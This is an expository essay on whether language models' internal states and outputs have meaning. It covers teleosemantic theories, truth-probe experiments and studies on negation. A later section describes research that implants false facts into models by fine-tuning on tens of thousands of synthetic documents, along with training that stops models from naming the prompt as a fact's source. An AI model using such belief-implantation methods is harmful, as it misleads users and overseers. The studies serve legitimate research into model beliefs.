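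On Millikan's account, most of a beaver's splashes can be false and still mean danger, because only the true ones helped earlier beavers survive. The ten false answers, however, earned the same reward as the true ones, and in all 100 cases the reward came because the raters believed the answer. So if the state's function is whatever brought about the reward, Millikan's method seems to favour a content about belief.

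The function can also be described more broadly, because companies ask for these ratings partly to get accurate answers and might replace raters who were usually wrong. The accuracy of most ratings then helps explain why a company keeps using this kind of training. The dispute resembles the one about whether a frog's signal means a small dark thing, a fly or food. A chatbot might track facts by tracking raters' beliefs, and its history alone may not show which of the two its states represent.

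Even on the belief view, a model's state can be mistaken about people, for example if it represents them as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia when nearly everyone believes that Canberra is. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that a system may not need states about the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned. If so, a chatbot's good answers about Australia are not enough to show that its states are about Australia.

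### Two routes to the world

The best-known challenge to the idea that a model's states concern the world is a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. It has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller think its signals about coconuts mean nothing to it. They argue that language models are in the same position.

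Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) disagree in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think that a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information. In their view, the first requirement is easily met. People write about coconuts because of their dealings with coconuts, so text carries information about coconuts. Most people have likewise learned about enriched uranium only from what others say or write, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

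The second requirement is harder to meet, and they suggest two ways a model might meet it, one of which is fine-tuning. In their example, judges compare answers only for how much truth and falsehood they contain, so training favours states that help the model give true answers. Those states have the function of tracking the relevant facts. A state with this function is mistaken when it fails to match the facts, so a model that sometimes invents things can still represent the world.

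Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal part of training. Pre-training produces most of a model's abilities, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether the model's states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate matter from how impressive the system is. This is fair, since a frog's signal can have content even though frogs lack a language model's abilities. But the reply does not answer the objection that the judges reward what they believe to be true.

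The other route, proposed more cautiously, is pre-training alone. There are many more ways of describing situations than there are situations. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways of mentioning a country's capital. A model could store 200,000 separate sentences, or it could store 200 capitals and 1,000 forms of words, for a total of 1,200 items. Training should favour the method that stores fewer items, and so favour states that correspond to the situations the text describes.

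But the 200 items might be pairs of words such as "France" and "Paris" rather than facts about countries. The need to save space explains why the model doesn't memorise sentences, but word pairs would save as much space as facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which developed states matching the positions of the pieces. They accept that games are a special case because of their strict rules, and expect pre-training to produce content about the world only in limited areas. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello are rather like a grammar, because they allow some moves and not others.

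On this theory, a model that got the right weights by chance would be like Swampman, and its states would represent nothing until training gave them functions. A camera would not be enough to connect a model to the world either. A network that learns only to match pictures with captions succeeds whenever the match is right, so it may represent only patterns in pictures and words.

In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robots whose training combines images, language and movement. At least some of these robots' states persist because they help the robot choose actions that get the right result. This is a clearer case than a chatbot, because a robot that reaches for a cup in the wrong place will miss it whatever anyone believes. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that the contents of a network's states may be partly or wholly alien, because training might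 favour states that track features for which people have no concept. If so, when we ask whether a state means "cat" or "the word 'cat'", the right answer could be neither.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that even if language models inherit their connection to the world from people, that does not explain what kind of internal organisation lets the connection guide what a model does.

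### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein draw five conditions from several theories of content rather than defending a single one. Two of the conditions, causal power and reasoning, come from Jerry Fodor's work. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five.

| Condition | What it requires | An example from their case |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Internal states carry information about the world | Researchers can read the Othello board from a model's activations |
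| Causal power | The states affect what the system does | Changing those activations changes the moves the model predicts |
| Reasoning | The states combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning | A model's judgments about what counts as a mop depend on what the object was made for and how someone uses it |
| Structure | Relations among the states match relations in the world | A model shown how red shades correspond to numbers can extend the scheme to blue ones |
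| Selection | A process like evolution produced the states | Training keeps weights that reduce the loss |

The range of evidence makes it hard to maintain that nothing inside these models represents anything. It is less useful for deciding what a particular state represents. A state that carries information about capital cities will usually also carry information about the words for them, and it can affect the output whether it represents the cities or the words. The colour example has the same weakness, because the way people talk about colours reflects how similar the colours are.

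Selection might help determine whether a model's internal state represents the world or text. But Goldstein and Levinstein say that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, which in pre-training means helping to predict text. They suggest that a model might still represent the world as a means of predicting text. This is possible, but one would have to show that a particular model does this.

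Goldstein and Levinstein also report contrary evidence. Some models that had learned that A is B failed to answer questions about whether B is A, and the Othello model may choose its moves partly by using thousands of narrow rules. They conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

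### When a match between model and world counts

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, examines the condition about structure more closely. Matches between structures are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog's brain does not represent asteroids. Williams holds that a match gives a state content only if the system uses the match. This means that the relations among the internal states must affect what the system does, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

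Relations between vectors can meet the first requirement. Suppose each word has a vector of only two numbers.

| Country | Vector | Capital | Vector | Capital minus country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | Paris | (2, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Poland | (5, 2) | Warsaw | (5, 5) | (0, 3) |

A model could get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a vector such as (0, 3) to its vector for "Poland". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick reported in 2024 that some models do something similar with much longer vectors. When they inserted the vector that a model had added for Poland while the model was processing "China", the model tended to shift towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, so adding a vector is at most part of how the models find capitals.

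The second requirement is harder to test, because the vectors might match either the relation between countries and their capitals or the pattern in which people use the words. The two are similar because people often write about real capitals. Williams suggests looking at cases where they differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's vectors to fit the real capitals better, then to fit the word patterns better, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

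They would also have to decide what counts as better performance. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word. To choose between these tasks, Williams looks at what training stabilised. Pre-training rewards the likely word even when it makes the sentence false, whereas fine-tuning can penalise an answer because it is false.

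A model with pre-training alone could still represent more than words. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and then shift towards a wrong answer. Its states would then represent real capitals as a step towards predicting text. Williams therefore leaves the question to experiments, but insists that they use the right measure of success. In 2023 Chen and colleagues took two models and disturbed the internal states that matched the locations of cities. The models became worse at naming the countries those cities were in. Williams points out that neither model had been fine-tuned with human feedback, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. They also didn't test the rival match between the states and word patterns.

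### Functions from what people use a model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes identifying a model's function from how people use it rather than from its history. Language models are artefacts, and people design and use artefacts for purposes. If people use a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its "deployment function", whatever engineers trained it to do.

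The parts of the model get their functions from what they contribute to this purpose, even if nobody knows what the parts do. Ancient Roman concrete lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so on this proposal the minerals' function was to form the plates, even though the Romans knew nothing about them. Similarly, if a state helps a chatbot answer questions by carrying information about capitals, its function is to carry that information, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

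The two approaches can lead to different verdicts on the same answer. Suppose a company runs a geography quiz using a model that has had only pre-training. A player asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney" because that word often follows in similar texts.

- If the model's training determines the function, and the state responsible tracks only word patterns, the state has done its job and nothing inside the model is mistaken.
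- If the quiz determines the function, and states of this type normally help by carrying information about capitals, the state is mistaken about Australia.

According to the abstract, the second verdict is more useful to researchers who study the insides of models. They usually care more about why a model fails at what people now use it for than about its past. This is a good reason for an engineer to describe the state as an error.

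It is less clear that the proposal explains what the state itself represents. If a novelist used the same model to write about an imaginary Australia whose capital is Sydney, the same pattern of activations would have a different function and would not be mistaken. Its content would change without any change in the model or its training. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know whether a model's states have meaning that doesn't depend on how people interpret them, but if a state's function comes from people's intentions, its meaning still seems to depend on people. The proposal also couldn't be a general theory of content, because nobody deployed Joan's brain, and the users' intentions must already have contents of their own.

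### What the model's sentences mean

A person can say something false even if nothing in her mind is false. For example, someone who reads aloud a false sentence in a language she doesn't know has not made a mistake about its subject. So what a language model's internal states represent is a separate question from what its output means.

Grindrod thinks it implausible that language models have contents of the kind that minds have, but argues that their output is still meaningful. An ant whose track in the sand happens to spell a sentence about Nero has not used the sentence meaningfully. A language model differs from the ant because its output depends on a language that already exists. Grindrod applies Millikan's view that words get their functions from the history of people copying them. That history gives "Paris" the function of referring to Paris, and a model's use of the word can be part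 of the same history. On this view, a chatbot's sentence about Paris can be false even if no state inside the chatbot is about Paris.

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as a model in the scientific sense, like a map or a set of equations. Ruyant favours the view that the norms for using such a model determine what it represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone uses it to navigate Brussels. By this standard, a language model represents a class of "appropriate" text that its makers define. They remove insults and low-quality text from the training data, then fine-tune the model to favour the style and behaviour they want. Each answer is an invented example of such text, and a person talking to a chatbot is taking part in a fiction.

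A false answer might then be a good example of the kind of text the makers wanted, just as a false line can suit a character in a play. But if the makers' standards exclude falsehoods, a model that gives a false answer has represented those standards badly. Ruyant accepts that the fiction can have real effects when people adopt a chatbot's words as their own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models' outputs have any literal meaning. They argue that a speaker's intentions help to determine what her words mean, and that language models have no such intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false because she meant the animal, even though her words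 fit the cricket bat.

They extend the argument beyond ambiguous words. "Boot" means part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and they think a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions she is following. Since any string of letters could have belonged to a different language, they conclude that every sentence needs such intentions.

If a chatbot writes "Paris is a small town", the sentence is false of the French capital but true of Paris in Texas. When a user has just asked about France, the question plausibly settles which Paris the sentence is about. Without such a question, nothing may settle this, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is strongest in those cases. It is weaker when applied to all output, because it depends on a view of meaning that Millikan rejects. On her theory, a beaver's splash means danger because of its function, whether or not the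 beaver intends to communicate. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn true things from chatbots, but they have to explain this without supposing that the sentences are true.

### One false sentence

Suppose that France has moved its capital to Lyon, and a chatbot writes "Paris is the capital of France". In the first case, hardly anyone has heard about the move, so nearly all text still names Paris as the capital and nearly all raters still prefer that answer. In the second, everyone has heard about it and engineers have trained the chatbot on new text and ratings, but it writes the same sentence. The table is based on the assumptions that Mallory's account extends to chatbots and that this chatbot's fine-tuning rewarded accuracy.

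| View | Hardly anyone knows about the move | Everyone knows about the move |
|---|---|---|
| States describe the contexts of words (Mallory) | Nothing is mistaken | A state is mistaken about how people use the word "Paris" |
| Fine-tuned states represent beliefs (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | Nothing is mistaken | A state is mistaken about what people believe |
| Training for accuracy gives states content about the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | A state is mistaken about France | A state is mistaken about France |
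| Functions come from use (*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*) | A state is mistaken about France, if people use the chatbot to find out facts | The same |
| The sentence gets its meaning from an existing language (Grindrod) | The sentence is false about France, whatever the states represent | The same |
| The model represents appropriate text (Ruyant) | Perhaps nothing, if the sentence is the kind of text the makers wanted | The model may be wrong about what text is appropriate |
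| The output has no meaning (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | The sentence is not false, but a reader who believes what it seems to say is mistaken about France | The same |

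## Experiments on whether language models hold claims or only associations

A chatbot that completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France" might hold a claim about Paris, or it might have only an association that makes "France" likely to follow those words. Both would produce the same answer, so researchers need tests that a chatbot should pass if it holds the claim but might fail if it has only the association.

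| Test | If the model holds the claim that Paris is in France | If it has only a link between "Paris" and "France" |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | It also accepts "Paris is a French city" | It may fail when the wording is unfamiliar |
| Negation | It rejects "Paris is not in France" | It may accept the sentence, because both words are still there |
| Consequences | It can work out that a visitor to Paris will need euros | It needs a separate link between "Paris" and "euros" |
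| Reasons | Good evidence against the claim changes its answer | Only further pairings change the link |

No single test is decisive. People also write about euros in Paris, so a model might have picked up the link between the two from text. A large network of such links might also hold a claim. But the more of these tests a model passes on new material, the harder it is to explain its answers as associations between pairs of words.

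### How a truth probe works

Some researchers look for truth in a model's activations, using a simple classifier called a probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train one as follows:

1. They collect sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. One set has 1,594 sentences, of which they keep back 478 for testing.
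2. They give each sentence to the model and record the activations at its last token in one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. They subtract the average of these lists from each one, which leaves a vector h for each sentence.
4. They find the vector w that best separates the true sentences from the false ones, using the formula below.
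5. They test the probe on the sentences they kept back, and then on sentences of other kinds.

probability that the sentence is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Suppose h has only two numbers and training gives w = (2, −1). If h is (1.5, 0.5) for "Paris is in France", then w·h is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If h is (−1, 0.5) for "Paris is in Japan", then w·h is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08. Researchers call w a truth direction.

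Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false sentence above every true one.

Training the probe does not change the model. But the probe can use any difference between the true and false sentences it was trained on, so a high score on similar sentences is weak evidence that the probe is detecting truth.

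### What wording alone predicts

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark concluded that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a direction of this kind. Their evidence came from probes, plots of the activations, and experiments in which they altered the activations. Probes trained on one set of statements often worked on another.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of this success the wording could explain by training classifiers on fragments of the words in each statement, without using a language model. On most of the datasets, these classifiers' accuracy was close to chance. But it reached 0.99 for statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 for statements that one is smaller, so high accuracy within those two sets is little evidence that a probe detects more than wording.

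A different set is a stronger test because cues in the wording of one set rarely help with another. The table gives accuracies for two versions of Llama 2, and chance is 0.5.

| Statements used for training | Statements used for testing | Wording alone | Probe, 13 billion weights | Probe, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish words and their English meanings | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
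| Locations of cities, plain and negated | Negated statements about Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Locations of cities, plain only | Negated locations of cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the second row, wording alone scores 0.50 below perfect, and the larger model's probe closes 0.49 of that gap, or 98 per cent. A link between particular cities and countries seems unlikely to help with Spanish vocabulary.

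The last row looks different. "Sixty is larger than forty" is true and "sixty is smaller than forty" is false, although the numbers come in the same order. A probe that had learned only whether the bigger number comes first would do very well on "larger than" sentences and very badly on "smaller than" sentences, which is roughly what happened in the smaller model. When a probe is trained on both kinds, it can't rely on the order of the numbers alone.

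This is a practical case of the disjunction problem. In plain statements about cities, "true" and "the city and country go together" apply to exactly the same sentences, so nothing in the training set distinguishes them. The first two rows show that the activations contain a direction that follows truth across several kinds of statement, but the last two show that a researcher can easily find a different direction instead.

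### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis and colleagues found that the answer also depends on the layer examined. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from the fourth layer on when tested on similar statements. But between the fourth and tenth layers, its AUC on negated statements was close to 0. It classified "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Australia" as false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both plain and negated statements.

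The researchers separated a direction that follows truth in every sentence from one that reverses when the sentence contains "not". At the seventh layer, the reversing direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10 per cent. By the twelfth layer each accounted for about 33 per cent, and after that the general direction accounted for more. So as the model processes a single sentence, its activations first resemble those of a system that has only linked Paris with France, and later reflect the "not".

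Probes transferred less well to harder statements. One set of statements gave the number of cities, out of five, that are in a given country, such as "exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. Even asking the model whether a simple fact was correct, instead of just presenting the fact, produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the original one.

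This is evidence against a single direction that marks truth everywhere, but it is weaker evidence against the view that models hold claims. Someone who knows where each city is may still lose count. A thinker can also hold a claim without judging that it is true. Similarly, a model might represent Paris as being in France without having a further state that labels the sentence "true", which is what a truth probe is meant to detect.

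### Unfamiliar wording

If a model holds a claim and not only associations between words, it should still represent the claim as true when the claim is reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by adding typing errors, changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translating statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the right answer. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score could not simply mean that a probe trained on the original wording did not work on the new wording.

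They measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average loss per token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token 0.1, the perplexity is 10.

On simple true and false statements, Llama 3.1 8B began with an AUC of at least 0.96 whether the researchers used a probe or asked the model directly. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, and it fell faster when they asked the model directly. The decline was about four times as steep on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It appeared in all four model families, and even for questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Performance fell less on some topics, such as marketing, than on others, such as history, but the amount of training text on a topic did not explain the difference.

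These results make it less likely that the models store facts in a form independent of wording, but they do not show that the models store only the wording. A person who reads French badly may be unable to judge a French sentence even though she would accept the same sentence in English. Likewise, a model might hold a claim but fail to connect it with an oddly worded sentence.

### Negation before and after fine-tuning

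*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), which compares six models before and after fine-tuning, gives the clearest sign of processing by association. Laubrock used d′ to measure how well true statements stood apart from false ones. The measure is 0 at chance and negative if false statements rank above true ones, and its maximum in this test was 4.54. OLMo 2 and Apertus did particularly poorly on negated statements about cities.

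| Measured on negated statements | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements, before fine-tuning | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Probe trained on plain statements, before fine-tuning | −1.28 | −1.43 |
| The model's own answers, before fine-tuning | 0.80 | −0.88 |
| Probe trained on plain statements, after fine-tuning | 0.69 | 3.05 |
| The model's own answers, after fine-tuning | 3.36 | 4.54 |

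Before fine-tuning, the direction that separated true from false plain statements tracked whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of "not", as an association should. Yet the first row shows that the same activations also contained the information needed to judge every negated statement correctly. The models made little or no use of this information in their answers.

Laubrock then copied activations from the fine-tuned OLMo 2 into the original version. Copying only the activations for the statement itself, at the twelfth layer, transferred 82 per cent of the improvement. So fine-tuning had changed how this model processed a negated sentence, not only how it worded its reply. In the three other models that Laubrock examined this way, copying transferred 45 per cent or less of the improvement.

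Two other models, Qwen3 and OLMo 3, judged all the negated statements correctly before any fine-tuning. Pre-training on text is therefore sometimes enough for a model to handle negation.

A related test uses only a model's answers. If a model treats a sentence as a claim and gives it a probability of 0.7, it should give the opposite claim 0.3. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) reports that models break this rule by more than their answers change when the same claim is reworded. Given relevant evidence, Qwen was exactly consistent on 215 of 288 pairs of opposite claims (75 per cent) and Llama on 210 (73 per cent). Using the word "not" made the mismatch larger in these two models but smaller in a third, Gemma, so negation does not fully explain it.

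### Training false facts into a model

True facts are a poor test of how a model uses a claim, because existing text already describes most of their consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models 24 false facts, at four levels of plausibility, and examining how the models used them.

| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
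| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

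The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each fact, and the researchers kept the most effective.
- **Direct editing:** a technique called AlphaEdit altered the weights that connect a subject with a stored fact about it.
- **Synthetic documents:** the researchers trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other texts that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

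They then tested whether the model applied the fact in new situations. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they asked it to program a smart oven, recommend safety rules for a bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

Prompting and synthetic documents both passed this test for most facts, but direct editing mostly failed. It often changed one sentence or consequence without changing the others, as one would expect if it replaced a single association.

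Only training on synthetic documents had an effect that lasted when the model was challenged. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a passage that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Models that had the fact only from a prompt often abandoned it. Those trained on documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In a test of Qwen3 32B on six of the facts, the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

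Egregiously false claims were the exception. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who held a single claim about gravity would presumably treat it the same way in both tasks.

The model usually adopted a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. When the researchers replaced the varied documents with many paraphrases of one text, the model answered direct questions about the fact just as well but did much worse on questions about its consequences. The paraphrases seem to have taught the model only to give an answer, while the varied documents also taught it to use the fact.

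The results are strong evidence that a trained fact can work like a claim, since the model applied it to tasks that the documents did not describe. The way the model acquired the fact looks more like association, because training strengthened whatever helped to predict the text, whether or not there was a reason to accept it. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened the training's effect only for the egregious facts, although the models could recognise the documents as false when asked. A reader who understood such a notice would have a reason not to believe the rest of the document.

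### Looking inside for the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also used a standard probe trained on ordinary general knowledge. Except in the egregious grade, it classified most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the implanted facts came from documents or from a prompt.

A more demanding probe looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B by the same method, added 20 true facts they had not implanted, and tested the probe on each fact after training it on the other 59. It identified most of the false facts but missed all those dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five about recent events before then.

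A probe's ability to tell two groups of facts apart does not show that the model disbelieves one group. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up that style. The standard probe can instead overstate belief. It classified prompted facts as true even though models often abandoned them under pressure, so its classifications were poor predictors of which facts the models would defend.

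In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get lasting effects from a prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked place at the start. They then put a new false fact in that place and gave the model a related task. For example, they stated that New York is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, then asked for a travel guide to the Canadian capital.

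The original model sometimes answered as if such a fact were true, but its answers almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as belief only if it used the fact without mentioning the source. On simple questions, the rate of belief was 0.09 in the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The effect was weaker when a user pushed back, and weakest for egregious facts and for events after the end of the training data.

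They also used a method that translates activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained a true one. In the trained model, they did not. So the original model distinguished, at least roughly, between what its prompt stated and what it had learned elsewhere, and training removed most signs of this distinction.

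The researchers then rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the rate again, but it also trained the model on the behaviour they were measuring. The model may have learned not to mention the prompt, and Sutradhar and Roger accept that behaviour alone cannot show whether it did.

### What a truth direction might be for

Even a probe that perfectly separated true statements from false ones would not show that the model's activations have the function of tracking truth. On theories like Millikan's, showing this would require knowing what the activations did that led training to keep them.

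*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way training could produce a truth direction. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. Suppose half the texts in a collection come from writers who always get capitals right and half from writers who always get them wrong. A network that doesn't distinguish the two groups can give the right capital a probability of only about 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. If it can identify the kind of writer from the first sentence, its loss on the next sentence falls almost to 0 for the writers who get capitals right.

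The researchers built a one-layer network that first memorised individual associations, in a few steps of training, and only much later came to separate true statements from false ones. They also found signs of the same pattern in larger models. In this account, the network uses the associations to build something that responds to truth.

On this account, the truth direction helps predict text by tracking whether earlier statements were true. But in a collection where most texts are right, it could equally be described as tracking whether statements agree with most texts. The two descriptions differ only for errors that nearly everyone repeats. One of the datasets that Haller and colleagues used, TruthfulQA, consists of questions about popular misconceptions, and their probes did well above chance on it before the researchers altered the wording. This is some evidence that activations distinguish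 true statements from popular ones. However, people also write articles that correct popular misconceptions, so a model could learn the difference from those articles.

It is also unclear whether the state implanted in the model by forty thousand invented documents is about cakes or about what documents say. If it is about cakes, it is false, because the invented documents describe baking incorrectly. If it is about what documents say, it is correct about the invented documents and wrong about most others. Either state would lead the model to program the smart oven for 450°F, so passing the tests for a claim does not show what the claim is about.

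### Having content and being able to correct it

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, argues that an answer to this question about content would still leave out corrective control, which is also important. A system has corrective control only if it has a working way to detect and repair new errors. Reynolds accepts that a language model's states may have content without it. Bickhard, by contrast, holds that a creature must be able to detect its errors in order to represent anything.

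Suppose again that France has moved its capital to Lyon and that a chatbot's answer is still Paris. On this account, the system can correct itself only if it meets five conditions, at least to some degree:

- News of the move can reach it.
- It can register that the news conflicts with its answer.
- The news does not simply repeat the original error, as an article written by the same chatbot might.
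- The conflict is specific enough to show what needs changing.
- The system can then change its answer in time.

A model that works only from its training text fails the first condition. It may still benefit from corrections that people made, such as those that went into a well-edited atlas. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability and contrasts it with live answerability, where a new fact can affect what the system produces now. The table applies the distinction to three tasks.

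| What the system has | Naming the new capital of France | Finding an error in a program | Saying how much lead is in a water sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text only | No route to the news | Can reread the program, but may repeat its mistake | Can only produce a plausible figure |
| A search tool | Can correct itself if the records are current | May find a description of a similar error | Works only if someone has measured and recorded it |
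| A way to run code | No help unless the code fetches current records | Can correct itself if a test fails | No help without a measurement |
| A separate checker | Helps if the checker has newer information | Helps if the checker makes different mistakes | Helps if the checker has a measurement |

Accuracy alone does not show how useful a checker will be. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. One checker passes 80 of the wrong answers and objects to 20 of the right ones. Another passes 20 of the wrong answers and objects to 80 of the right ones. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but the second catches 80 errors and the first only 20, though the second also raises more false alarms. Reynolds therefore wants researchers to measure both how often a checker repeats the model's errors and how often it objects to correct answers.

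A route for correction can exist without having any effect, as when everyone ignores the alarm on a faulty thermometer. In *Believe It or Not*, the models received four turns of argument that could have corrected their false facts, but they usually kept them.

Reynolds treats the text-only model as a limiting case, since many current systems also search the web, run programs, read images or pass their work to a checker. While Reynolds was preparing the paper, a coding agent reported that some sources were unavailable, and Reynolds gave it access to them by pointing it to a local library. Reynolds predicts that each tool should help mainly with the tasks that need it, so searching should improve answers about records more than answers that depend on a fresh measurement. Reynolds proposes experiments to test this but has so far run the analysis only on simulated data.

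A model's ability to correct itself can vary independently of what its states are about. If France moved its capital from Paris to Lyon, a chatbot with a search tool would replace "Paris" with "Lyon" whether its states were about France or about what people write about France. A text-only model with a state about France would be mistaken after the move, even though it had no way to find out.

Corrections may not last, either. During training, engineers can run the programs a model writes and adjust its weights whenever a test fails, but this stops when training ends. If a user later corrects a chatbot's mistake, the chatbot may give the right answer for the rest of the conversation. Unless the system saves the correction for use in later conversations, it is likely to repeat the mistake with the next person who asks.
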